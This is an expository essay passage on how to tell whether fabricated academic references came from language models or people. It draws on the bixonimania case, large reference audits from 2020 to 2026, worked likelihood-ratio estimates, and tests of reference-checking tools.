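            second preprint (May 6, 2024)
               /                  \
        web search          chatbot's answer
               \                  /
         Cureus paper (November 27, 2024)
```

The authors had a reason to do their own search. Their patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild cases. Anyone trying to explain that result might well search for blue light and dark circles, and the second preprint has "Blue Light" and "Periorbital Hyperpigmentation", the medical term for dark circles, in its title.

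They also didn't need to read beyond the abstract, which describes bixonimania as "recently identified", suggests a link to blue light exposure and ends by recommending more research into the mechanism. The sentence in *Cureus* matches the abstract on each point, except that it describes the recommended research as already in progress. The abstract doesn't mention that the participants were made up. It does include the skin types Q and Z, which a dermatologist should have noticed, but people looking for a citation often skim.

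Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that the authors had not read the research. They probably hadn't read the full text, but that doesn't help to choose between the routes, because a person who skims an abstract and a chatbot that summarizes it will produce much the same sentence.

The reference doesn't settle the matter either. It has the preprint's full title and exact web address, and it lists the same three authors as the preprint's page. The preprint's note on who did what mentions a fourth, N. Skanesson, so the reference probably comes from the page's bibliographic record, directly or through some other tool. This is evidence against a chatbot working from memory, which would often get such details wrong. It is hardly evidence against a chatbot that had searched the web, because the same record would have been in its search results. The sentence and its reference are about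 as likely to come from a search-equipped chatbot as from an ordinary web search (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so anyone who was undecided before seeing them should still be undecided.

Other evidence could separate the two:

| Evidence | For an ordinary search | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and chat records | A visit to the preprint from a page of search results | A saved answer that brings up bixonimania |
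| Drafts of the paper | Notes taken from the abstract before the sentence appears | A passage that matches a chatbot's answer word for word |
| Details in the sentence | Something from the preprint that chatbots left out | A mistake that chatbots added to the preprint's account |

Even these could leave a mixed case, in which a chatbot suggested the preprint and the authors then opened it themselves.

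The last row in the table is the textual critic's method, and the word "melanosis" is the one candidate for such a detail. It appears in neither preprint, but it does appear in the *Cureus* paper and in an answer about bixonimania that ChatGPT gave in March 2026. If ChatGPT had been using the word in 2024, its use in the paper might be a trace of an answer that the authors had seen. But "melanosis" is their ordinary term for dark circles and is in the paper's title, so they would have used it whatever their source. The ChatGPT answer also came more than a year after the paper, so the chatbot may have picked up the description from it. Only an answer from before the paper was written could be evidence of copying, and it would need to share something more distinctive with the paper than a standard medical term.

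The other two irrelevant references might be informative, but the retraction notice doesn't identify them. One may be the sixth, which the paper cites for a statement about Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder, although its title is about the history of the concept of stress. Chatbots do cite real articles for claims the articles don't support, but authors also do this when they renumber a reference list in a hurry.

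The authors may still have used a chatbot. The planted error proves beyond reasonable doubt that their claim goes back to Osmanovic Thunström's team, but it cannot show whether the claim passed through a language model on the way.

### A thought experiment: an error that only a chatbot could supply

A planted error could prove that a person had copied from a model only if it were available from the model and nowhere else. The following test shows what would be needed, though no one is known to have run it.

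Suppose a company adds a hidden instruction to every question its chatbot receives about canals, telling the model to mention a certain engineer who never existed. A computer creates him by randomly picking a first name from a list of 400, a surname from a list of 10,000 and a birth year from a range of 100, which gives 400 million possible engineers. The company discards any match with a real person, never publishes the engineer's details and deposits a dated copy of them with a notary.

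The random draw makes the base rate calculable. Let $N$ be the number of possible engineers and $p_i$ the probability that a student who invents one without any help will come up with engineer $i$. The computer picks each engineer with probability $1/N$, so the chance that the two agree is

$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \cdot \frac{1}{N} \le \frac{1}{N}$$

because the $p_i$ add up to at most 1. It makes no difference that students prefer common surnames. With accidental errors, the $1/N$ would be replaced by a second person's habits, and people's habits resemble each other. For the engineer, the chance of coincidence is about 1 in 400 million, whatever habits the student has.

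The first essay to mention the engineer would therefore have to depend on the chatbot, unless someone at the company had leaked the name. Later essays would be weaker evidence, because once the first one was online, another student could copy the name from it without opening the chatbot. The company's secret would then be a public falsehood, like bixonimania.

The company could reduce this problem by drawing a different engineer's name for each account. An essay containing the name would then point to the account that received it. It still would not identify who used the answer, since the account holder might have passed it to a friend.

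A company that planted a false name in its chatbot's answers would be lying to its customers. Some would check the name and lose confidence in everything else the chatbot had told them, and others would teach it to children as fact. Developers can instead mark a model's output by slightly biasing its choice of words in a pattern that a program can detect later. Paraphrasing tends to destroy that pattern, but a false name can survive extensive rewriting.

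### Marker texts in training data

A technique already in use resembles this thought experiment but tests for copying in the opposite direction, by the model. Authors, publishers and researchers sometimes plant a marker, such as a long random string or an invented sentence, in documents that a developer might collect as training data, to find out whether the model learned from those documents. People who write tests for language models also use such strings so that developers can recognize the test files and leave them out of the training data.

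A model may never write the marker out in full, but someone with access to its probabilities can still look for traces. The document's author generates, say, 1,000 random strings by the same method, puts one in the document and keeps the other 999 private. After the model's release, the author measures the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model has never encountered any of them, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the highest probability. If it does have the highest, that is good evidence that the developer trained the model on the document or a copy of it.

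This is evidence that a model copied a document, but it doesn't show whether a person copied from a model. A student whose essay contained the marker could have taken it from the document itself, just as the *Cureus* paper could have taken bixonimania from the preprint.

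## How often fabricated references appeared before language models

Before treating a false reference as a sign of a language model, a reader has to know how often people cited non-existent works without a model's help. A map publisher who plants a false street knows that nobody else is likely to invent it, but we don't know this about an ordinary false reference.

How absurd a reference looks is a poor guide to whether a language model made it up. Suppose an essay cites volume 412 of a canal-history journal that has published only 60 volumes. A person could make this error by copying "41(2)", meaning volume 41, issue 2, and leaving out the brackets. Suppose another essay cites an article that does not exist, but names a real canal historian as its author and gives a sensible title and a correct volume number. This reference looks normal, but no single slip would produce it.

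The strength of an error as evidence of copying depends on how much more often models make it than people do. If both make a certain error once in a million references, its likelihood ratio is 1, however ridiculous the error is. If models make another error once in a hundred references and people make it once in ten thousand, the ratio is 100, even if the reference looks respectable.

The human rate also depends on what counts as an error. Simkin and Roychowdhury found that misprinted references to real papers were common long before chatbots. Researchers looking for fabrication therefore usually search for titles that match no known work, since a wrong page number leaves the title intact.

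### Counting unmatched references in 2.5 million papers

Zhao and colleagues made the largest count of this kind that includes the years before ChatGPT. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025 and excluded the 18.2% that had no title. A program searched for each remaining title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic works. It accepted a record if the two titles differed by at most three characters, with looser rules for long or shortened titles.

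When the program found no match, a language model classified the reference as academic or non-academic. It also extracted the title again where it could, because software that reads reference lists sometimes mistakes a journal's name for an article's title. A second search with the corrected titles left 1.54% of references unmatched, and Zhao and colleagues looked these up in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a record of the work itself, or if its title appeared in at least three other places, such as the reference lists of other papers. This rule avoids many false alarms, but it counts a non-existent article as real once enough people have cited it.

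Some references still had no match, even in papers written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their share was fairly stable until then, and rose steeply from mid-2024. To measure the rise, Zhao and colleagues used the regression

$$U_{ijt} = \alpha + \sum_{t \ne t_0} \epsilon_t\,\mathbb{1}\{T=t\} + \gamma_j + \eta_{ijt}$$

where U is 1 if reference i, to a work in venue j, has no match in month t, and 0 if it has one. The term γ allows for differences between the venues that authors cite, since databases cover some journals better than others, and η is random error. That leaves ε, which is how much likelier a reference is to be unmatched in month t than in November 2022 (t₀). Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, list the resulting estimates for 2025:

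| Collection | Main contents | Excess unmatched references | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 260 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 480 |
| SSRN | Manuscripts in the social sciences | 1.91% | 50 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 370 |

Zhao and colleagues multiplied the excess by the number of references to get a total of 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections in 2025. Their data did not cover the last months of the year, so they estimated those months from an exponential curve. The total is therefore partly a forecast and is less exact than its six digits suggest.

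The rise was also larger in subfields where authors seemed to use language models more. Zhao and colleagues estimated model use by running an AI detector on a sample of arXiv abstracts. Across subfields, the correlation between estimated model use and excess references was 0.441, or 0.363 with a different way of detecting model use. The higher figure accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. This is what one would expect if models were a major cause, but other differences between subfields could explain much of the remaining variation.

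These figures can't show whether a particular reference was hallucinated, because the program finds no match for either an invented article or a real paper from an obscure workshop.

### From a rate to a single reference

The estimate still says something about one reference drawn at random from those without a match. Suppose that the unmatched rate was u₀ before language models and is u now, and that nothing else has changed. Out of every u unmatched references, u₀ would have been there anyway, so the share attributable to models is

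$$p = \frac{u-u_0}{u}$$

Zhao and colleagues use the same formula, with the excess ε in place of u − u₀. They show their baseline rates only in charts. The scale for arXiv runs from 0.2% to 0.7%, and the baseline plus the excess of 0.39% has to fit on it, so u₀ was probably between 0.2% and 0.3%. If u₀ was 0.25%, the current rate is 0.64%, and the share of unmatched references produced by a model is 0.39/0.64, or 61%. The share would be 66% if u₀ were 0.2% and 57% if it were 0.3%. So the odds that a model produced an unmatched reference in a 2025 arXiv paper are only about 3 to 2 if nothing else is known about the reference.

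As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. In every collection, the proportion they judged non-existent agreed with the formula's estimate within the margin of error. With 100 references, that margin is about ten percentage points either way, so the check is rough.

The students checked whether the works existed, but could not tell whether a person or a model had invented those that didn't. If people had been inventing many references all along, the students should have found more non-existent works than the formula attributes to models. They found no clear surplus, which suggests that the baseline consists mostly of real works that the search missed.

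This matters when somebody has already established that a work does not exist. Missed real works are then no longer a possible explanation, and only the human inventions in the baseline compete with the model. Call their rate h. The share attributable to models becomes

$$p' = \frac{u-u_0}{(u-u_0)+h}$$

If h were a fifth of arXiv's baseline, or 0.05%, this would be 0.39/0.44, or 89%. The fifth is only a guess, but it shows how much a careful search can add. Going through the volume and finding that the article isn't there is stronger evidence than a program finding no match.

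### What people found when they checked by hand

Xu and colleagues give a better idea of the human rate. They examined about 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security. Their program flagged 2,530 references, which people spent about a month checking. Just over half (1,301) were valid, and 490 were to websites and other non-academic sources. Only 739 were invalid. Nobody could trace 603 of these, and the other 136 were to real papers but had the title or other details wrong.

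From 2020 to 2024, the proportion of papers with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98%, averaging 0.89%. In 2025 it rose to 1.61%. The excess-share formula gives (1.61 − 0.89)/1.61, or 45%, so the old rate would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025.

Papers in this sample have 39 references on average, so 0.89% of papers works out to roughly one invalid reference in 4,400, about a tenth of arXiv's unmatched rate before ChatGPT. Both rates in the formula for arXiv have to come from the same kind of paper and the same kind of search. Using the conference rate as h would raise the share attributable to models to about 95%, but that figure would mean very little, because the conference papers have different authors and were tested differently, and the excess at these conferences is also far below arXiv's.

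One of the invalid references was in a paper for the 2022 USENIX Security conference. It cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 systems conference paper, but Xu and colleagues found no such paper in the complete proceedings. USENIX Security 2022 took place before ChatGPT was released, so the reference almost certainly came from a person. A researcher could easily make this kind of error by citing a colleague's submission that the conference later rejected. Xu and colleagues suspect something similar in another case, where the cited paper may have been internal or restricted.

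In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) used a much stricter definition. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid publication behind it and it contained verifiably made-up details. Of 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021, they singled out 464 as suspicious. Thirty of these, in 14 papers, met the definition, and all 14 papers were from 2025 or 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's main conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

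The human rate of fabricated references could be above zero even though Denny and colleagues found none before 2025. They first tried to match each reference to the digital library of the ACM, a professional society for computing. They looked for suspicious cases among the 39,620 that matched, but followed up only 904 of the 73,968 that didn't, choosing those that seemed to cite computing-education venues. They would have missed an invented article in a psychology journal. Suppose that 25,000 of the references they did examine date from before 2025. When a search of n items finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), or about one in 8,000 here. The checkers also worked from the papers themselves, so they could see how old each one was and may have been more willing to attribute a strange reference in a 2021 paper to human error.

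*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports non-existent references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences, again after checks by hand. According to Denny and colleagues, 20 of the papers were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. As a share of all papers, that is an increase from about 0.3% to 2.6%. But the sample starts in 2024, so it doesn't show how common such references were before chatbots.

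### Why a pooled share may not fit the case

Imagine an archive with equal numbers of references in history and machine learning. In history, 0.5% of references had no match before language models, because historians cite obscure works. The rate is still 0.5% because, in this example, historians never ask a chatbot for sources. In machine learning, the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.9%. The archive's overall rate therefore rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, and the formula gives 57% as the share of unmatched references that came from models. But the correct share is zero in history and 89% in machine learning.

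Real collections are mixed in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of hallucinated references among authors who worked alone or in small teams. They also found that authors who cited such references had published less before 2023 than comparable colleagues. Even a share calculated for the right field may not suit a particular author. The probability is much lower than the field's average for someone whose notes show that they copied every reference from a printed bibliography, and much higher for someone with a saved chat full of invented articles.

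The share is the probability that a model produced the reference, which can differ a good deal from the probability that the author used a chatbot for references. The arXiv figures have a baseline of 0.25% and an excess of 0.39%. Suppose that half of authors get references from chatbots. The whole excess comes from that half, so among them it doubles to 0.78%, and their unmatched rate is 0.25% + 0.78% = 1.03%. Everyone else's rate stays at 0.25%. The likelihood ratio for chatbot use is then 1.03/0.25, or about 4, and since the prior odds are even, the probability that the author used a chatbot for references is 80%. The probability that a model produced the reference is still 61%, because people who use chatbots also cite obscure works.

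A fabricated reference may add almost no evidence for the looser claim that an author used a model for something. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of being written with a model's help. If that is right, the looser claim was already likely to be true of such a paper. Whether the author let the model choose the sources is a separate question.

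### Biomedical papers since 2023

The best-known figures come from a letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues, summarized in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 cited a work that did not exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

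ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Many papers published in early 2023 were probably finished before then, but some published later that year may contain references invented by a model. With 2023 as the baseline, the formula gives the models' share for early 2026 as 1 − 277/2,828, or 90%. The true share would be higher if models had already contributed in 2023, and lower if something else caused part of the rise.

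Topaz's team used a different method from Zhao and colleagues, so the counts are hard to compare. Badalova and Mayr explain that Topaz's team started from the identifiers attached to references, such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give to an article. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and they could not find its title in the major databases. They checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046, in 2,810 papers.

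Those figures imply roughly one fabricated reference in 12,000 for 2025. Zhao and colleagues' excess for PubMed Central, the source of both samples, is one in 370, or about thirty times as many. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition, since Topaz's team left out invented references that had no identifier. Practical Neurology adds that the team estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones it had missed. The increase within either study is informative, but a rate of fabricated references can't be interpreted without knowing which test produced it.

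### Could something else explain the rise?

The excess-share formula attributes the whole increase to language models. It would be wrong if databases had become worse at covering what authors cite, if the matching had become less reliable, or if people had started inventing more references without a model's help.

Indexing is a serious concern because Zhao and colleagues compared references from every year with recent databases. A paper cited in 2020 has had years to get into those databases, while one cited in 2025 may have had only a few months. This alone could make the unmatched rate rise towards the end of the period. What people cite and where they post can also change. For example, SSRN began to take in many papers from outside the social sciences, although the increase remains when Zhao and colleagues exclude those papers.

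The students' search is the best answer to this worry. They checked references from the third quarter of 2025, when indexing delays would have been worst, and found about as many non-existent works as the formula predicted. If missing records had caused the rise, the students should mostly have found real papers.

For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues also excluded references to venues that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, to avoid mistaking translated titles from small foreign journals for fabricated ones. This filter probably removes some fabricated references too, since a language model can make up the journal as well as the article.

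Matching errors are common. In the digital library that Denny and colleagues used, the stored text of a reference often differed from the reference in the paper. This was the most common cause of the author discrepancies that they examined by hand, explaining 229 of 828. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of survey papers about AI, tries to separate such errors from fabrication. A reference whose DOI leads nowhere counts as a broken link. Otherwise, it counts as a parsing error if its best match in the databases scores at least 25% for similarity, and as a likely fabrication if the score is lower. This is better than treating every failed match as a fabrication, but the categories are crude. A model can invent a DOI, so a fabricated reference can count as a broken link, and a real paper that is missing from the databases can count as a likely fabrication.

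A constant amount of noise wouldn't affect the excess, because it is in both u and u₀ and cancels out. The noise would have to increase from mid-2024 to be mistaken for the effect of language models. Zhao and colleagues varied their matching thresholds and got a similar rise each time, so a badly chosen threshold probably doesn't explain it.

False alarms matter a great deal to someone checking a single essay. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference-checking tools on 104 references, 71 of them real, and the tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real ones. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 real ones. At those rates, it would probably find the one non-existent reference among 1,000, but it would also flag about 500 real ones. The test covered only three documents, and typical reference lists may be easier for the tools to read. Even so, a warning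 from such a tool is little more than a reason to look the reference up.

Checking only titles can also miss fabrications. Of the 30 hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues found, 17 had a real title and made-up details, so a title search would have accepted them. Zhao and colleagues, however, regard real titles with wrong details as a minor part of the problem, and cite an analysis by Florian Tramèr of SPY Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich. The share of such references may vary from field to field.

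That leaves the possibility that people are inventing more references themselves. Practical Neurology reports that Topaz's team could not determine the cause of the fabrications. The team mentioned careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made papers to people who need publications. Paper mills existed long before 2022, so they would have had to grow or change their methods very quickly to produce this rise. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers with a few unmatched references, not from a small number full of them. That looks more like ordinary authors who didn't check a few sources, though there are extreme cases, such as a paper on urinary surgery in which Topaz's team flagged 18 of the 30 references.

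An influx of inexperienced authors is harder to rule out. Newcomers may make more mistakes whether or not they use a chatbot, and they may be most common in the fast-growing subfields where model use is also highest. The regression controls for the venues that authors cite but not for who the authors are. But inexperience would mostly produce garbled references to real works, and the students were finding references to works that didn't exist.

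The delay is puzzling too. ChatGPT had been available for about 18 months before the steep rise in Zhao and colleagues' data, and the conferences that Xu and colleagues studied showed no clear rise until 2025. Xu and colleagues suggest that early chatbots did little damage and that the jump came with AI agents, programs that can write whole sections of a paper with little supervision. That might explain their own data, but it fits less well with the rise in fabricated references in preprints, which was already under way in mid-2024. If researchers gradually went from using chatbots to polish sentences to using them to find sources, that shift and the usual delay before publication would explain both rises, but nobody has shown that this happened.

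A fabricated reference can come from both a paper mill and a language model. If a mill sells a paper with references that a chatbot invented, the named author may never have used a chatbot.

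## How a model's false citation differs from a human mistake

Some false references are much more typical of a language model than others, and a count of them doesn't capture this difference. Even without a second text for comparison, a reader can examine how a reference is wrong.

### Real pieces that don't belong together

A model's false reference usually contains a good deal of truth. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one that a model produced in an experiment. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", supposedly in the 2022 volume of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. No such article exists, but Schleider has published research on single-session interventions, and the other two have published with Schleider. The volume and page numbers are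 plausible, and the DOI begins like the journal's real ones, although it leads nowhere.

Each piece of a model's text only has to fit the pieces before it. In a citation, the topic leads to a specialist and the specialist to their usual co-authors, but nothing ensures that the topic and the names all belong to one publication.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, has published a list of 100 such references from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The list, in Shmatko, Adam and colleagues' *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, includes these:

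- A reference on compressing neural networks has most of the authors of one real paper, the title of a second and the arXiv identifier of a third.
- Another credits the economist Claudia Goldin with "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap", which matches none of her works. The volume and pages belong to an unrelated article.
- A third has the right title, conference and year for a paper on speeding up language models, but every author is wrong except for one surname, Leviathan.

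The Leviathan reference may have started out as "Leviathan et al." A person who wants the full list of authors has to look it up and will normally find the right names, whereas a model can fill in likely names without looking them up.

Models also make more ordinary citation mistakes. Naddaf and Quill describe a study in which researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were to works that didn't exist, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often in the DOI. Faulty references to real works therefore outnumbered invented ones by almost two to one.

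Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-equipped models the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete bibliographic entries. Only 50.9% of the 2,793 entries were correct in every field. Some entries had the wrong author, title and venue, as if the model had substituted another work, while others had only one wrong field. A single wrong field looks just like a human slip, so it is hardly evidence that the writer worked without a model.

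### The mistakes people make

Authors misspelled names and gave wrong years, journal titles and DOIs long before chatbots existed. Most of these errors have one simple cause, such as a mistyped digit, and leave the rest of the reference correct, so a reader can usually work out which publication the author meant.

People can also merge two references. One reference on GPTZero's list attributes "DeepFM", a paper on predicting which links people will click, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. The title comes from one real paper, and the authors, year and conference come from another. An author could easily produce this by copying an entry in a bibliography file and changing only the title, so it is much weaker evidence that a model wrote the reference than the one assembled from three papers.

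Software can introduce stranger errors. Another entry on the list gives "Why Physically-Based Rendering" as its author and contains the number 127137, which is probably the page range 127–137 without its dash. The other details match a real article, so a bad import into a reference manager would explain both errors.

Databases also spread errors. *HalluCitation Matters* describes faulty records for a 2019 paper on safe exploration by Alex Ray and two colleagues. The records left out Ray, the first author, or gave a wrong arXiv identifier, and that identifier has since spread to hundreds of citations. A human author who trusted a database can therefore cite an identifier that leads to the wrong paper. About a dozen of GPTZero's 100 references have an arXiv identifier that leads to a different paper, which would be weak evidence on its own.

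### Two wrong references compared

Denny and colleagues found both of these references in papers on computing education:

| | "Neurological divide" | "Programming Is Hard" |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Real | Real |
| Authors given | Krueger, Santander, Weimer, Leach | Weintrop, Krishnamurthi, Fox |
| What is wrong | Huang and Liu are missing after Krueger | None of the three wrote the paper |
| DOI | Not given | Correct |

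Someone copying the first reference could have skipped from Krueger to Santander and left out the two names in between, an error like a scribe's eye-skip. Models drop authors too, so the omission could have come from a person or a model. Denny and colleagues found that missing authors were by far the most common kind of author error, and did not count these omissions as hallucinations.

The second reference is harder to explain as a slip. Weintrop, Krishnamurthi and Fox are all prominent in computing education, so they are likely names for a model to supply. A person who had merged two references would probably have taken all three names from one other paper, but Denny and colleagues found that the three published nothing together in 2023. They may have written an older paper together, which would be worth searching for. The correct DOI makes a human error even less likely, because anyone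 who followed it would have found the real authors, and a reference manager would have imported their names.

The likelihood ratio depends on how often models and people make each error. Suppose that 3% of references from models leave out some authors, compared with 2% of those that people write unaided. The ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 20% initial probability that a model produced the reference to 27%. For the second error, suppose that 1% of references from models credit a real title to unconnected specialists. Denny and colleagues found no such case before 2025, but on the earlier estimate the human rate could still be as high as about one in 8,000. Even at that rate, the ratio is 80, which would raise the probability from 20% to 95%. The model rates are invented, but under most reasonable assumptions the second error would be much stronger evidence than the first.

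Several errors in one reference can be stronger evidence than one, if no single slip would explain them all. Another reference that Denny and colleagues found has a real title, four wrong authors and a first page of 974, although no paper in those proceedings starts on that page. If the author had copied the names and page from a neighboring paper in the same volume, a paper would start on page 974. If people get the authors badly wrong in one reference in 1,000 and the page wrong in one in 50, and the two errors are independent, they will make both in one in 50,000. A model that generates the whole reference without looking it up can easily get both wrong. In the "DeepFM" reference, by contrast, the authors, year and conference are all wrong for the title, but a single copying error explains all three.

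The most obviously fake references may be weaker evidence than they look. Two of GPTZero's examples give the author as "Firstname Lastname", and one also lists the identifier as "to be updated". A model can write these placeholders, but so can a person who plans to fill in the details later. A better clue is that neither title matches a real work.

### Ansari's analysis of 100 references

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted GPTZero's 100 references by their most prominent fault. They came from 53 papers.

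| Category | References | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | No part matches a real work |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | Real and false details are mixed |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | A working identifier leads to a different paper |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2 | Blanks such as "Firstname Lastname" remain |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | The title suits the field but belongs to no real work |

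Ansari concludes that models mostly invent references instead of corrupting real ones, but the 66% may be specific to this list. Only 13 of Denny and colleagues' 30 hallucinated references were wholly invented, and the 17 with real titles all had at least some false authors. GPTZero's tool flags references that it can't find online, whereas Denny and colleagues also looked for real titles with the wrong authors. Ansari coded the references alone, so nobody tested whether a second person would sort them the same way. Also, 13 of the 100 references came from a single paper.

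Ansari also reports that all 100 references had more than one kind of fault. This largely follows from the method, which gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category. The categories also overlap. An invented article with a suitable title counts as both a total fabrication and a semantic hallucination, and 50 of the 66 total fabrications have both labels. Still, Ansari is probably right that these references tend to have several faults at once. GPTZero's comments list several wrong details for most of them, and Rao and Callison-Burch saw the same pattern in entries they knew came from a model.

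A bigger problem with treating these features as signs of a model is that GPTZero assumed they were when it compiled its list, so the list can't show that they distinguish models from people. GPTZero's staff chose which flagged references to list, and their definition covers errors that are "common to LLM generations, but rare in human-written text", such as combined titles and invented authors. It leaves out misspellings, dead links and other errors that a person might plausibly have made. A reference in which a model got only the page number wrong would be left out, while one in which a person combined two papers could be included. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, GPTZero's Alex Cui said that wrong citations existed before AI but had become more frequent. This doesn't show how often people made these particular errors.

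Avoiding the circularity requires references whose origin is known. Grounded AI, another company that checks references, had two models write 20,000 papers and recorded their most common citation errors. To compare these with human errors, someone would still have to apply the same tests to references from before chatbots. Naddaf and Quill report that Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, says the problems his team saw in 2025 differ from those it found earlier, but they give no figures. Denny and colleagues come closer to this comparison because they examined papers from 2021 to 2026 in the same way and found hallucinated references only in the last two years.

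Ansari draws two further conclusions that the data don't support well. The first is that the 49 papers with only one or two false references show "minimal AI use". An author could have taken a whole bibliography from a chatbot and removed all but two of the false entries. The second is about an invented paper called "Neuralrgb-d", which is cited in a NeurIPS paper on a method called NFL-BA. Ansari suggests that a model learned the reference from an earlier preprint that also cites it. But that preprint is also about NFL-BA and looks like an earlier version of the same paper, so the authors most likely kept their own reference list.

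### Nearly 3,000 papers checked by hand

*HalluCitation Matters* covers all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences. Software extracted about 740,000 references from the PDFs and selected those that seemed to cite the ACL's archive or arXiv. Another program compared their titles with those in these two collections and two broader databases. It flagged a reference if no title there was at least 90% similar to the cited one, measured by the number of characters that would have to change. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers.

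The three researchers then checked the flagged papers by hand, following any link or identifier and otherwise searching the web for the title. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they could find no such work, or if the reference got at least two key details of the closest match wrong. They stopped checking a paper once they found one hallucinated reference. They confirmed hallucinated references in 295 papers, 154 of them from EMNLP 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the first filter ignored references to most other journals and conferences.

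A single flag meant very little:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Confirmed by hand | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 42 | 86% |

False references evidently cluster in particular papers. Even if they were scattered at random, papers with more flags would be more likely to contain one, since each flag is another chance to find one. But if every flag had the 5.45% chance seen in papers with one flag, only about 20% of papers with four flags would contain a hallucinated reference, and 61% did. False references would cluster if some authors relied on a model and didn't check its output, but also if an author had copied several entries from a bad bibliography.

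Most affected papers had only one or two flagged references among dozens of good ones. Of the papers with four or more flags, 77% contained a false reference, but checking only those papers would have found just 59 of the 295 affected papers.

### Reference checkers and their false alarms

A reference checker extracts the references from a document, looks them up in databases and flags those that don't match. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report that their program, RefChecker, can scan a conference's papers for about four cents each. When the databases have no match, RefChecker searches the web before reporting a result.

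Badalova and Mayr's test of five such tools also gives the likelihood ratio of a warning, which is the share of problematic references that a tool flagged divided by the share of good ones it flagged:

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |
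| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |

A warning from most of these tools only roughly doubled the odds that the reference had a problem, and a warning from HalRef didn't change them. HalRef was designed for papers in the ACL's format, so the test may have been unfair to it. The problematic references also included ordinary mistakes, so these ratios are even weaker evidence that a model was involved.

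Many false alarms start when software misreads a PDF. In *The 17% Gap*, an early version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) audited 50 survey papers about AI and classed 17% of their 5,514 references as "phantoms" that no search could find. İlter attributed 78.5% of those phantoms to garbled text extraction. Only 48 references, 0.9% of the total, had no recognizable match. Another 154 phantoms had dead DOIs, but at least 33 of those DOIs had probably lost their endings during extraction.

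The databases cause false alarms too. When Denny and colleagues compared authors' names with the ACM's records, their program flagged 1,278 references. In 450 cases, it had matched the reference to the wrong work. Of the remaining 828, only 225 had a real author error. Others were acceptable variants, or committee reports that people cite in many ways. In one record, a special character had split the surname Chesñevar in two.

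Even the publications that screening flags as most suspicious need checking. For Naddaf and Quill's article, *Nature* and Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and *Nature*'s reporters then examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one work that apparently doesn't exist, but the references in 22 were genuine. The other 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

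Tools also differ in what they look for. Russinovich and colleagues count a reference only if the work doesn't exist or its author list is substantially wrong, so they ignore a wrong year or venue. *CiteAudit* (2026) calls a reference hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all its essential details. Read strictly, this definition would include a real paper cited with the wrong year, although *CiteAudit* says minor formatting errors don't count. Neither definition depends on whether a person or a model made the mistake.

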